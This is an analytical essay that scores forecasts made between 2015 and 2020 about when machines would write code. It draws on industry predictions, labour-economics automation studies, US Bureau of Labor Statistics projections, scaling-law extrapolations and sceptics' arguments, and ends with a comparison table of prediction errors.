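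In the 2017 essay, Karpathy also expected Software 2.0 to spread first wherever a computer could test the results easily and repeatedly, and this was more useful for forecasting than the essay's main claim. He was thinking of tasks like winning at Go or labelling a picture correctly, but writing a program that has to pass tests also meets this condition. AI has advanced fastest on programming tasks that do, such as contest problems and the large, easily checked projects that Redwood Research described. A reader who applied the rule to programming might have guessed the order of events quite well, though not the dates.

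Pete Warden, an engineer at Google, gave the date that Karpathy had left out. In *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (Warden, 2017), he predicted on 13 November 2017 that in ten years most software jobs wouldn't involve programming. That deadline, November 2027, is still almost a year away. Whether he is right may depend on whether telling an AI agent what to build counts as programming. If it doesn't, some jobs at the leading AI companies already fit his description, including that of the Anthropic employee who had gone five months without writing code. Even so, it seems unlikely that most software jobs in the world will fit it by the deadline.

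Even if engineers do stop writing code, Warden will have been wrong about the reason. He expected them to train neural networks instead. He and Karpathy both worked with neural networks at companies that were investing heavily in them, which let them see early what was happening but also gave them a reason to expect the technology to spread everywhere.

### Websites from pictures

The best-timed forecast in this group appeared in a tutorial on the blog of FloydHub, a company that rented out computers for training neural networks. In January 2018, Emil Wallner wrote there that within three years deep learning would change front-end development, which is the work of building the parts of a website or app that people see. He expected faster prototyping and a lower barrier to making software. The Next Web reprinted the post as *How you can train AI to convert design mockups into HTML* on 11 February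 2018, so the forecast dates from then at the latest.

The tutorial showed how to train a network to look at a picture of a web page and write the code for it. The network predicted one piece of code at a time, and each prediction became part of the input for the next. One version of the network could not handle websites chosen at random, and the final version used only 17 simple symbols, which ordinary software then turned into web code. But Wallner's network wrote code piece by piece, as Codex later did, and he named computing power as the main barrier. On both points he was closer to what happened than the specialists in program synthesis were.

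The best date for the change in front-end development is June 2021, when the Copilot preview came out, which gives a ratio of a little under 1.2. A generous judge could choose July 2020, when Sharif Shameem showed his GPT-3 tool for web pages, two and a half years after the forecast. That gives a ratio of 0.8, but few people could use the tool, so it hadn't yet changed front-end development. Wallner did very well on either date, although a prediction of "change" is easy to satisfy.

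His network built on pix2code, by Tony Beltramelli, founder of the start-up Uizard. In a talk at a London conference that Verdict AI covered, Beltramelli said his long-term vision was for a designer to sketch an interface on paper with a customer and generate the code directly from the drawing. OpenAI demonstrated almost exactly this with GPT-4 in March 2023. Although Beltramelli had a product to sell, he gave no date, called his work a proof of concept, and pointed out that it would fail on buttons with strange shapes.

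### Kite's bad timing

Adam Smith founded Kite in 2014 to make an AI assistant that would complete programmers' code. The company was a bet, though not itself a forecast, that the product would become good enough to sell before the money ran out. Kite lost this bet. According to DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*, 500,000 developers used the product but wouldn't pay for it. Kite launched a paid version in May 2020, but too few people bought it, despite Kite's claim that it made programmers 18% more productive.

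Kite stopped work in 2021. In its farewell post in November 2022, the company said it had been more than ten years too early (Kite, 2022). Smith's explanation was that even the best machine-learning models didn't understand the structure of code, as reported in Silicon Republic's *AI-assisted coding start-up Kite sunsets after failing to take flight* (2022).

If Kite was more than ten years early in 2014, the right time to start selling an assistant was after 2024. Such assistants came into everyday use between June 2021 and May 2024, so Kite was seven to ten years early. Smith was roughly right about the length of the wait but too pessimistic about how much of it was left, since GitHub had already been selling Copilot for five months when he announced Kite's closure.

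Kite's design may have hurt it as much as its timing did. DevClass notes that Kite did all its processing on the programmer's own computer, which would have ruled out a model as large as the one behind Copilot. A founder whose company has failed also has a reason to blame timing, since the alternative is to admit that a competitor built a better product. Smith made this judgment in 2022, so it does not count as a forecast from 2015 to 2020.

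### Who gave a date, and who stood to gain

Of the six researchers or research teams, only Billings and colleagues gave a checkable date. Two of the five executives, investors and analysts gave one, as did two of the five developers and founders (not counting Kite). Forrester named a year but no checkable event.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Ruling in December 2026 | Ratio of actual to predicted wait |
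|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban, February 2017 | Coders out of work | 2022 | Wrong | At least 2.0 |
| Warden, November 2017 | Most software jobs don't involve programming | November 2027 | Open | At least 0.9 |
| Billings and colleagues, December 2017 | Machines write most code | 2040 | Met at Anthropic, open for the world | 0.4 at Anthropic, at least 0.4 for the world |
| Wallner, January 2018 | Deep learning changes front-end work | January 2021 | About right | 0.8 to 1.2 |
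| Gartner, October 2018 | 40% of new projects have AI co-developers | End of 2022 | Probably missed by about a year | About 1.2 if pilots count |

Most of these people stood to gain if others believed that automated programming was coming. If that had distorted their forecasts, we would expect their dates to be too early. Cuban's was, but he had the least to sell. Gartner and Wallner had clearer commercial reasons to promise rapid change, yet their forecasts were the two most accurate, most likely because they were predicting the easiest events, only three or four years ahead. Wallner's forecast required a change in one kind of work and Gartner's required an assistant on some teams, whereas Cuban's required machines to take over whole jobs.

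Five forecasts are too few to say much about incentives. They also aren't a fair sample, because magazines and bloggers repeated the striking predictions. An engineer who told colleagues in 2017 that little would change for five years probably didn't make the news, and nobody has gone back to check whether such forecasts were right.

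## What did studies of jobs and automation predict for programmers?

Labour economists rated programmers along with hundreds of other occupations, such as dentists and roofers, and they had no programming tools to sell. Their predictions about programmers are therefore a fairer sample than the ones that made the news.

The economists' scores differ from the forecasts in the surveys and on Metaculus. A capability forecast predicts when a machine will be able to do a specific thing, such as write quicksort. The economists instead split each occupation into tasks or skills, judged how well machines could handle each one, and combined those judgments into a score for the whole job. Many of them gave no date, whereas respondents to the 2016 survey did give one, though distant, for the automation of AI researchers. Some also left open whether machines would replace workers or help them.

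### 48% for programmers, 4% for developers

The most famous of these studies is *The Future of Employment*, a working paper from September 2013 in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. A journal published the paper online in 2016 and in print in 2017. Its predictions start from 2013, though citing it as Frey and Osborne (2017) can make it look like a forecast from the middle of the 2015 to 2020 period.

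Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Dishwashers and paralegals got a 1, while nurses and lawyers got a 0. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, and none of the 70 was a software job.

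They then took nine ratings for each occupation from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what workers do. The ratings covered the skills that they thought machines would find hardest:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces
- **Creativity:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- **Social intelligence:** perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others

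A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort things into groups, worked out how these ratings related to the 70 labels. It then gave each of 702 occupations a score, f, and converted the score into a probability:

Probability of computerisation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. These are the results for some of the computing occupations:

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
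|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Security analysts, web developers and network architects | 21% |
| Developers of systems software | 13% |
| Developers of applications | 4.2% |
| Computer systems analysts | 0.65% |

In American job statistics, developers design software and programmers turn the designs into working code. Many people do both, so it is odd that the estimated risk of automation is more than ten times higher for programmers than for developers. The gap presumably comes from developers' higher ratings for originality and social skills.

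The 48% for programmers may also mean very little. Frey and Osborne set up the classifier to return 50% for any occupation that was very unlike the 70 they had labelled. A result of 48% could therefore mean that programmers resembled both the automatable and the safe occupations, or that the classifier had almost no relevant data.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and checked it against the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation with each label, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but the labels could still be wrong. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked other people in early 2017 to judge the same 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne had marked 37 as automatable. The average was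 31 among 200 AI experts and 29 among 101 robotics experts, so both groups were somewhat more cautious than Frey and Osborne, whose other results all depended on these labels.

### The better forecast was in the text

Frey and Osborne made much bolder predictions about software in the body of their 2013 paper than in its table. They wrote that even software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". They expected large databases of code to eventually let algorithms learn to write programs from a person's specification, and they thought such algorithms would probably come to outperform human programmers.

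This prediction comes close to describing Codex, which appeared eight years later. It was also closer to what happened than most of what specialists in program synthesis were writing at the time, though it gave no date beyond "eventually". Yet the same paper gives application developers only a 4.2% chance of computerisation. Its classifier couldn't take the argument about databases into account, because none of its nine ratings measured how much recorded work a machine could learn from, and programmers had put an enormous amount of their work on the internet.

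Frey and Osborne were also vague about timing. They expected machines to be able to do the high-risk jobs, those above 70%, after an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They thought progress would then slow before it reached the medium-risk group, which includes programmers, mainly because robots would still be clumsy. That reasoning makes sense for electricians and mechanics, but writing code doesn't require physical dexterity.

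If we take two decades as the deadline for every occupation, we can score the forecasts in September 2033 by whether the whole job has been automated, which hasn't happened as of December 2026. The squared error will be 0.23 for programmers and 0.002 for application developers if it still hasn't happened by the deadline, and 0.27 and 0.92 if it has. But a missed deadline wouldn't prove Frey and Osborne wrong, because they estimated whether automation was feasible and declined to predict how many jobs companies would automate.

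### Patents and task ratings

Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, tried to avoid relying on experts' opinions by using patents. He collected 16,400 AI patents and extracted pairs of verbs and objects from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease". He then looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's job descriptions. A doctor who interprets tests to diagnose a patient's condition would score highly if many AI patents were about diagnosis.

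Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, a report from the Brookings Institution, published Webb's scores for a range of occupations. The average job scores 0, and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Frey and Osborne's probabilities for some of the same jobs are very different:

| Occupation | Webb's exposure score | Frey and Osborne's probability |
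|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 1.96 | 48% |
| Registered nurses | 0.44 | 0.9% |
| Plumbers | 0.22 | 35% |
| Web developers | −0.07 | 21% (in a combined category) |
| Restaurant cooks | −1.37 | 96% |

Webb's method did much better on programmers and cooks. By 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and restaurants still needed human cooks. More generally, Muro and colleagues found that AI exposure was highest in well-paid jobs, while Frey and Osborne had expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers.

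But the patent method also made plumbers more exposed to AI than web developers. Eight months after the report came out, Sharif Shameem was using GPT-3 to write parts of web pages. The most common verbs in the patents help explain the mistake. They included "recognize", "predict", "detect" and "classify", which describe the AI of the 2010s well. "Generate" was also on the list, but the things generated were typically images, warnings and recommendations, not code. Programmers may have scored highly because they analyse and test things, which would make their score right partly by luck.

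The scores don't predict whether programmers would lose their jobs. Muro and colleagues explain that exposure means only that some effect is likely, good or bad. A score of 1.96 would be compatible with programmers becoming unemployed or earning twice as much. The researchers give no date more specific than the near future.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, asked online workers to rate 2,069 work activities against 23 statements about what machine learning needs to succeed. Across all occupations, including software jobs, they found that most included some tasks that suited machine learning, but few if any consisted entirely of such tasks. They therefore expected companies to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them.

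They were judging the technology of 2018, not forecasting 2026, but their sentence about redesigning jobs has held up well for programmers. Engineers at the leading AI companies now spend much less time writing code and more time deciding what agents should build and checking the results. However, the sentence would have fit just as well if AI had learned to test software but not to write it.

### The official projections

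The US Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly projects how many people will work in each occupation ten years later, and these forecasts are much easier to check. In December 2015, it projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 8% between 2014 and 2024, and that the number of software developers would grow by 17%. Its later projections from this period were similar, with a fall of 7% to 9% for programmers and growth of 21% to 24% for developers over ten years.

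The bureau expected fewer programmers mainly because companies could hire them in countries with lower wages. It expected more developers because demand for software was growing, especially for mobile apps, health care and security. It added automation as a reason for the decline in programmers only in later editions. Frey and Osborne had noted that the bureau's projections assumed normal technological progress, without breakthroughs.

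The first set of projections has now reached its end date:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2014 | Projected change by 2024 | Actual change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 329,000 | −8% | −63% |
| Software developers | 1,114,000 | +17% | +52% |
| Both together | 1,443,000 | +11% | +26% |

The bureau correctly predicted the direction of both changes but greatly underestimated their size. The comparison is approximate because the bureau revised its job categories in between. Employers also probably retitled some programmers as developers without changing their work much. The combined figure is therefore more reliable than the two separate ones, and it grew more than twice as fast as the bureau expected.

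Most programmer jobs disappeared, and the employment figures match Frey and Osborne's ranking of programmers as far more vulnerable than developers. But for most of the decade, code-writing machines can't have been the reason. The number of programmers had already fallen to about 186,000 by 2020. Nearly 70% of the decline happened before OpenAI described Codex, when the best tools could finish a line of code.

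### Has AI taken programmers' jobs since 2022?

The best evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from data on workers at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022 to July 2025, while employment of older developers held up much better.

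In August 2026 the same researchers published *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, which covers AI-exposed jobs in general. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find that AI was displacing workers throughout the economy.

AI would plausibly affect beginners first, because companies often give junior programmers small, well-specified tasks, and AI has become very good at those. Senior programmers spend more of their time deciding what to build and dealing with other people.

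The evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Generative AI*, the Banque de France (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it finds no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

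Several factors other than AI could plausibly explain the decline in software hiring. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic. Interest rates began to rise sharply in March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund projects that wouldn't earn money for years. Starting that year, American companies also had to spread the tax deduction for software development over at least five years instead of taking it all at once. Job advertisements for software developers were already falling in the second half of 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November.

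Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to rule out explanations other than AI in their 2025 paper by comparing workers within the same company, and they still found an employment gap for young people in jobs exposed to AI. This method accounts for shocks that affect a whole company equally, but it works less well when a company responds to higher interest rates by cancelling its software projects first. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

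Even a fall in employment that AI definitely caused wouldn't tell us how much code machines were writing. The number of programming jobs depends on how much software people want as well as on how much work it takes to make:

Jobs = amount of software × hours of work per unit of software / hours per worker

Suppose AI halves the hours needed for each piece of software. If customers want the same amount of software as before, half the jobs disappear. If lower prices lead them to want three times as much, the number of jobs rises by 50%. Machines do the same share of the work in both cases. *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market?* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Tambe, 2019) lists five ways machine learning can change the demand for workers besides replacing them, including this increase in customer demand when costs fall.

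The opposite mistake is also possible, since employment could fall well before AI can do the work. A company might stop hiring junior programmers because its managers expect AI to improve.

Job counts are most relevant to the last of the six events, a software job done end to end. If machines could do the whole job cheaply, companies would have little reason to keep employing people to do it, however high the demand for software. In 2024, companies still employed about 1.7 million software developers in the United States.

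## What did people extrapolating from larger models and more computing power predict?

Frey and Osborne's classifier could not account for how much recorded work a machine could learn from. A small group of AI researchers and writers focused on that record. They expected a neural network that predicts text to keep improving as its makers gave it more text, computing power and parameters, which are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Internet text includes a lot of code, so a large enough network might learn to program even if nobody had designed a method for programming.

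Codex came about in much this way, and the people who extrapolated from scale are now well known for having been right about it. But it's hard to find a statement they made before July 2021 that predicted when machines would write code.

### From prediction error to code

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its error on one token is:

Error = −ln(probability given to the token that really came next)

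If the model gave the right token a 10% chance, the error is 2.3. At 50% it is 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. Researchers average the error over a large amount of text that the model hasn't seen.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the average error changes with the size of the model. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In January 2020 they reported that, with enough text and training, the error follows a power law:

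Error = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary. Under this power law, increasing N by a given percentage cuts the error by a fixed percentage, whatever the model's size. Doubling the parameters cuts the error by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 16%.

The formula gives an error of 2.3 for a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.6 for one the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion. So a model 117 times as large typically assigns the right token a probability of about 20% instead of 10%.

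Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and computing power. They advised anyone with ten times the computing power to make the model about five times larger and only double the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this advice led to models as large as GPT-3. They also calculated that their laws would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, only about six times the size of GPT-3. They thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

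Web pages include programming tutorials, answers to programmers' questions and whole programs, so a model trained to predict web text also learns to predict code. To predict the next token of a Python function well, a model has to keep track of which variables exist. It also helps to know what the function is for, which a comment above it often explains. A model that predicts such text well enough can write the function from the comment alone.

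The formula gives the error for a model of any size, but not which skills the model will have. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen compares two models predicting the pronoun in a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. One model guesses between "he" and "she" at random, and the other always gets it right. Anyone would notice the difference, but it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character.

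The average could hide an improvement in programming in the same way. Suppose 1% of the text is code, and the model's error on code is the same as on everything else. Halving the error on code would be an enormous improvement, but it would lower the overall error by only 0.5%, a tenth of the effect of doubling the model's size. Kaplan and colleagues recognised this problem and compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth for decades without showing which technologies are behind it.

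Scaling laws alone could not predict test scores, so *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post, extrapolated them from the results of eight models in the GPT-3 paper. This method requires existing results from several models on the same test, but the 164 problems that became the standard test for writing short functions were first released with Codex.

### A goal and a trend from OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders were interested in automated programming long before they had a scaling law. In *Special projects*, Sutskever, Amodei and Altman (July 2016) listed four problems that they wanted researchers to join OpenAI to work on. One was to build an agent that would win online programming competitions, because a program that could write other programs would be "very powerful".

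This was a goal with no date or probability, and people often set goals they expect to miss, so it gets no score. They also didn't propose a method, so the post isn't evidence that they expected larger language models to achieve it.

OpenAI reached the goal nine years later, when its system solved every problem from the ICPC World Finals. In 2026, OpenAI entered a system in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for the world's best competitive programmers. The system beat all the human finalists by solving all five algorithm problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, a human had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model in the contest's other division, which has open-ended problems (Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding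 competition*).

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A fuller version of the analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, suggested that this growth might continue for several more years, but cautioned that past trends could not show what would happen in the meantime. It did not name any skill, in programming or anything else, that the extra computing power would bring.

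According to Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do most of what people can do.

Garfinkel thought the same numbers were, if anything, a reason for pessimism. If computing power had grown much faster than people realised, then each improvement in AI had required much more computing power than they realised. The growth also couldn't last. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and that the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. If a run needed $5 million of hardware in 2018 and the cost rose tenfold each year, it would pass a trillion dollars in 2023. Falling prices would delay this somewhat. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) described the growth as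 "astoundingly fast", and Garfinkel cites Carey as expecting it to hit physical and financial limits within a decade.

The growth slowed almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computing power. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine completes in a day at a million billion operations per second. At OpenAI's rate, the largest run in May 2020 should have used more than 500 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, the largest neural network of its time, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a later analysis of more systems, found a doubling time of 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021.

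Garfinkel was right that the growth in computing power couldn't last, but he also expected progress in AI to be underwhelming by the time it slowed. Instead, GPT-3 could write simple programs, and Codex followed a year later. A company could have afforded to train something close to GPT-3 in 2017, but the biggest training runs then were for games like Go. GPT-3's date depended on when somebody decided to spend that much on predicting text, which couldn't have been predicted from trends in computing power.

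### The demonstration at Build

In May 2020, at Microsoft's Build conference, Sam Altman showed a language model that wrote Python functions from a name and a comment. OpenAI had given it extra training on code from GitHub, as WIRED reported the following year. Fourteen months after the demonstration, OpenAI described Codex, which did something very close to this.

Datamation's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI That Creates Offspring* lists writing code among the model's "initially unexpected" abilities. OpenAI had trained the model on code, so the ability can't have been entirely unexpected by then. But if the first signs of it surprised the people who built the model, they hadn't forecast it.

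VentureBeat (2020) called the demonstration "even more mind-blowing" than an earlier one in the same presentation, though the writer had cautioned that Microsoft staged the earlier one and must have chosen its examples carefully. On 23 May, a commenter on dmm's (2020) blog post *OpenAI code generation breakthrough* predicted that the system would "probably become something ready quite soon". The commenter reasoned that Altman had a reputation to lose and nothing to gain from showing a dead end.

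That comment is the closest this group came to a timed forecast of code generation, and it proved right when GitHub opened the Copilot preview thirteen months later. But "quite soon" could mean six months or three years, so we can't calculate a ratio. The forecast was also much easier to make than the Metaculus crowd's, because by then anyone could watch a video of a machine writing code.

### Gwern and GPT-3

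OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper a week or so after the demonstration. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that most researchers were unimpressed and scoffed at the waste of making a model a hundred times larger for moderate gains on benchmarks. Gwern thought GPT-3 was extremely important because it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do, and because its prediction error was still falling along the expected curve. If the error kept falling, Gwern thought, much larger models would gain abilities that GPT-3 lacked.

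Gwern's judgment of GPT-3 has held up very well, but he said little about code. In *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), he linked to the paper on IntelliCode Compose and mentioned GPT-3's ability to complete code from a few examples. In the longer essay, he mentions GPT-3's "mostly working" JavaScript tutorials. He also asks whether people would soon be discussing a much larger system, trained on text, video and other data, that could plan and work on thousands of tasks "such as coding". In 2025 he added a note to say, roughly, yes. The question was a good one, but it isn't a forecast. He has also revised the essay since 2020, so undated passages are weak evidence of what he thought then.

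He used the curves to estimate that a model with about a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would have an error of 1.24, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3. But when he asked himself what the larger model would be able to do, he answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody else who did.

Gwern also seems to have overstated how much the error had fallen by the time of GPT-3. He says it halved, from 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's error was 2.3, so the error fell by only about a quarter. If GPT-3 gained so much new ability from a smaller fall in error than he thought, it would be even harder to predict what abilities the next fall would bring.

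Gwern did not foresee GPT-3. He had expected the gains from scale to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters, and he says he was surprised when they continued. In a forum comment, he nevertheless argued that deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who believed a few early advocates of scale, and that "even the dates" were roughly right. Those dates come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that computers cheap enough for researchers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. Moravec's forecast was impressive, but it was about hardware, so a programmer in 2015 couldn't have used it to guess when a machine would write a working function.

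### Cotra's report

The most careful extrapolation of the period was *Draft report on AI timelines*, which Ajeya Cotra posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. She forecast when AI would transform the world economy, picturing a system that could do almost anything a person can do from a computer, including a software job end to end. Her date for transformative AI is therefore also roughly the latest date by which she would have expected machines to do the whole job, but it doesn't show when she expected the five easier events.

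She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then worked out when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew how much was needed, so she averaged several guesses. One was based on a comparison with the human brain, and another on the total computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s.

That event hasn't happened, so the date can't be scored yet, but some of the estimates behind it can. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

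She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She lowered that rate for her own estimate, partly because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than on a broad one. She also warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any of the others.

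The mistake matters a great deal because the growth compounds. Her model had overall effective computing power growing about 3.6-fold a year, while the actual growth was about 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Astral Codex Ten reports that a similar model with the corrected numbers gives a date of about 2030 for AGI. The correction uses data from after 2020, so it can't improve the original forecast, but it suggests that her reasoning was sounder than her date.

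Other LessWrong users posted their timelines in 2020, but usually for human-level AI, a much broader event than any of the six. Daniel Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenario came out in August 2021, a month after Codex.

### What the sceptics doubted

The best-known sceptics argued about intelligence in general, so progress in automated programming tests their claims only indirectly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in early 2020 that GPT-2 had learned which words go together without learning how the world works. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in 2019 that doing well at a task shows little intelligence if the system has had almost unlimited practice. He designed ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

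Someone who agreed with them would have expected language models to write common functions well and to fail on unfamiliar problems. That described the models well for several years. GPT-4 could write most of the short functions in the Codex test but failed badly on harder, newer problems. OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky recalled that its attempts at contest problems were so bad that they would crash the isolated computer that ran them (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*).

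By September 2025, language models could solve unfamiliar programming problems. The ICPC problems were new, and OpenAI's system solved all of them. Besides making models larger, OpenAI and other companies had since 2024 trained them to reason at length before answering, which let them use more computing power on each problem. Astral Codex Ten counts this as one of only two sharp bends in the recent history of AI. So the sceptics had a point if they meant that a larger GPT-3 would not be enough, but they were wrong if they meant that language models could never solve unfamiliar programming problems.

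Some programmers had a different doubt. In the week of the Build demonstration, a member of the Future of Coding community wrote that generating Python was "not exciting", because people who can't program also struggle with version control, installing packages, setting up servers and much else. That was a fair criticism of Codex, which wrote a function and left the rest to the programmer. It applies much less to the agents of 2026, which routinely do these tasks too.

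A few experts have since admitted that they saw none of this coming. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson invited such admissions in a blog post in late 2023. Ernest Davis, who has written critically about AI with Marcus, replied that in 2010, 2016 and even 2019 he hadn't foreseen the boom. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that in 2010 the theory seemed to rule out such progress for the foreseeable future.

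### Foresight or early recognition?

| Statement | Kind | Time given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and colleagues, July 2016: an agent that wins programming contests | Goal | None | Perfect ICPC score in September 2025 |
| OpenAI, May 2018: computing power may keep growing as fast | Trend, with no skill attached | Several more years | Growth slowed almost at once |
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020: larger models will make smaller errors | Forecast of prediction error | None | Held for GPT-3 |
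| Comment on dmm's blog, May 2020: the Build demonstration becomes usable | Forecast of code generation | "Quite soon" | Copilot preview 13 months later |
| Gwern, 2020: larger models will gain new abilities | General expectation | None | Right |
| Cotra, September 2020: transformative AI | Dated forecast | Around the 2050s | Not yet |

The table's only dated forecast of an event isn't about programming, and its only forecast of code generation came after Altman had shown it working. On this evidence, the group recognised code generation early. That was still useful, because someone who took the Build demonstration seriously in May 2020 was a year ahead of most people.

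Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight, he knows of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. He remembers wondering in 2014 why nobody was building a better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed the experts had a good reason. His recollection shows that the idea was available to an outsider six years before GPT-3, though it doesn't count as a forecast because he reported it later. He now thinks his mistake was to demand evidence from people who expected dramatic change but not from those who expected things to stay the same.

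It's also hard to know how much credit the believers in scale deserve, because we mostly remember the ones who were right. Gwern lists five early believers in neural networks, including Moravec and Sutskever, but he doesn't list the people who extrapolated from other trends and were wrong. If twenty people each back a different theory of AI, and each has a 10% chance of being right by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will seem to have predicted the outcome.

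Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the same difficulty in a comment on Aaronson's post. He thinks the futurist Ray Kurzweil does little more than assume that exponential curves will continue. But Kurzweil's record is better than Norvig's, so Norvig has come to trust Kurzweil's predictions more.

In March 2019, a month after GPT-2 came out, a LessWrong user made a set of predictions about GPT-3. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* reviews them. A commenter there points out that the user wrongly expected GPT-3 to learn from more than text, when it turned out to be a larger GPT-2. The commenter advised predicting results, such as a model with over 100 billion parameters, without guessing how a company would achieve them.

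A forecaster's full record is better evidence of skill than one famous success. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) graded 11 predictions about AI he had published a year earlier. He judged seven right and four wrong, and put his Brier score at 0.22. He did best where he could extend a series of numbers. For example, he extended a graph of Atari video game scores by eye, predicted a median of 300% to 500% of a human tester's score, and saw a system reach 434%. But that success depended on a system that used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best result he knew of with resources similar to those of the earlier systems was 223%.

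## Which forecasters came closest when all are scored the same way?

Only 13 forecasts from 2015 to 2020 give an author, a date, an event in automated programming and a deadline. The table below lists them roughly in order of difficulty, from short functions to a whole job. For the surveys and Metaculus, the predicted date is the group's median. An error of +3.1 means the predicted date was 3.1 years after the event, and a negative error means it was before the event.

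| Forecaster | Event | Predicted | Happened | Error in years | Ratio of actual to predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, mid-2016 | Python code for simple algorithms (short functions) | August 2024 | July 2021 | +3.1 | 0.6 |
| 2019 survey, October 2019 | Python code for simple algorithms (short functions) | Mid-2027 | July 2021 | +6.1 | 0.2 |
| Metaculus, January 2020 | Programs write programs (short functions) | November 2026 | July 2021 | +5.4 | 0.2 |
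| Billings and colleagues, December 2017 | The coffee problem (a hard short program) | 2040 | March 2023 | +17 | 0.2 |
| Wallner, January 2018 | Deep learning changes front-end work (assistant) | January 2021 | June 2021 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gartner, October 2018 | 40% of new projects have AI co-developers (assistant) | End of 2022 | Third quarter of 2023, if pilots count | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2019 survey, October 2019 | Serious vulnerability found by reading code (nearest to real codebases) | Start of 2025 | November 2024 | +0.2 | 1.0 |
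| 2019 survey, October 2019 | Winning the DEF CON finals (a hacking contest) | Late 2027 | No known win | Open | At least 0.9 |
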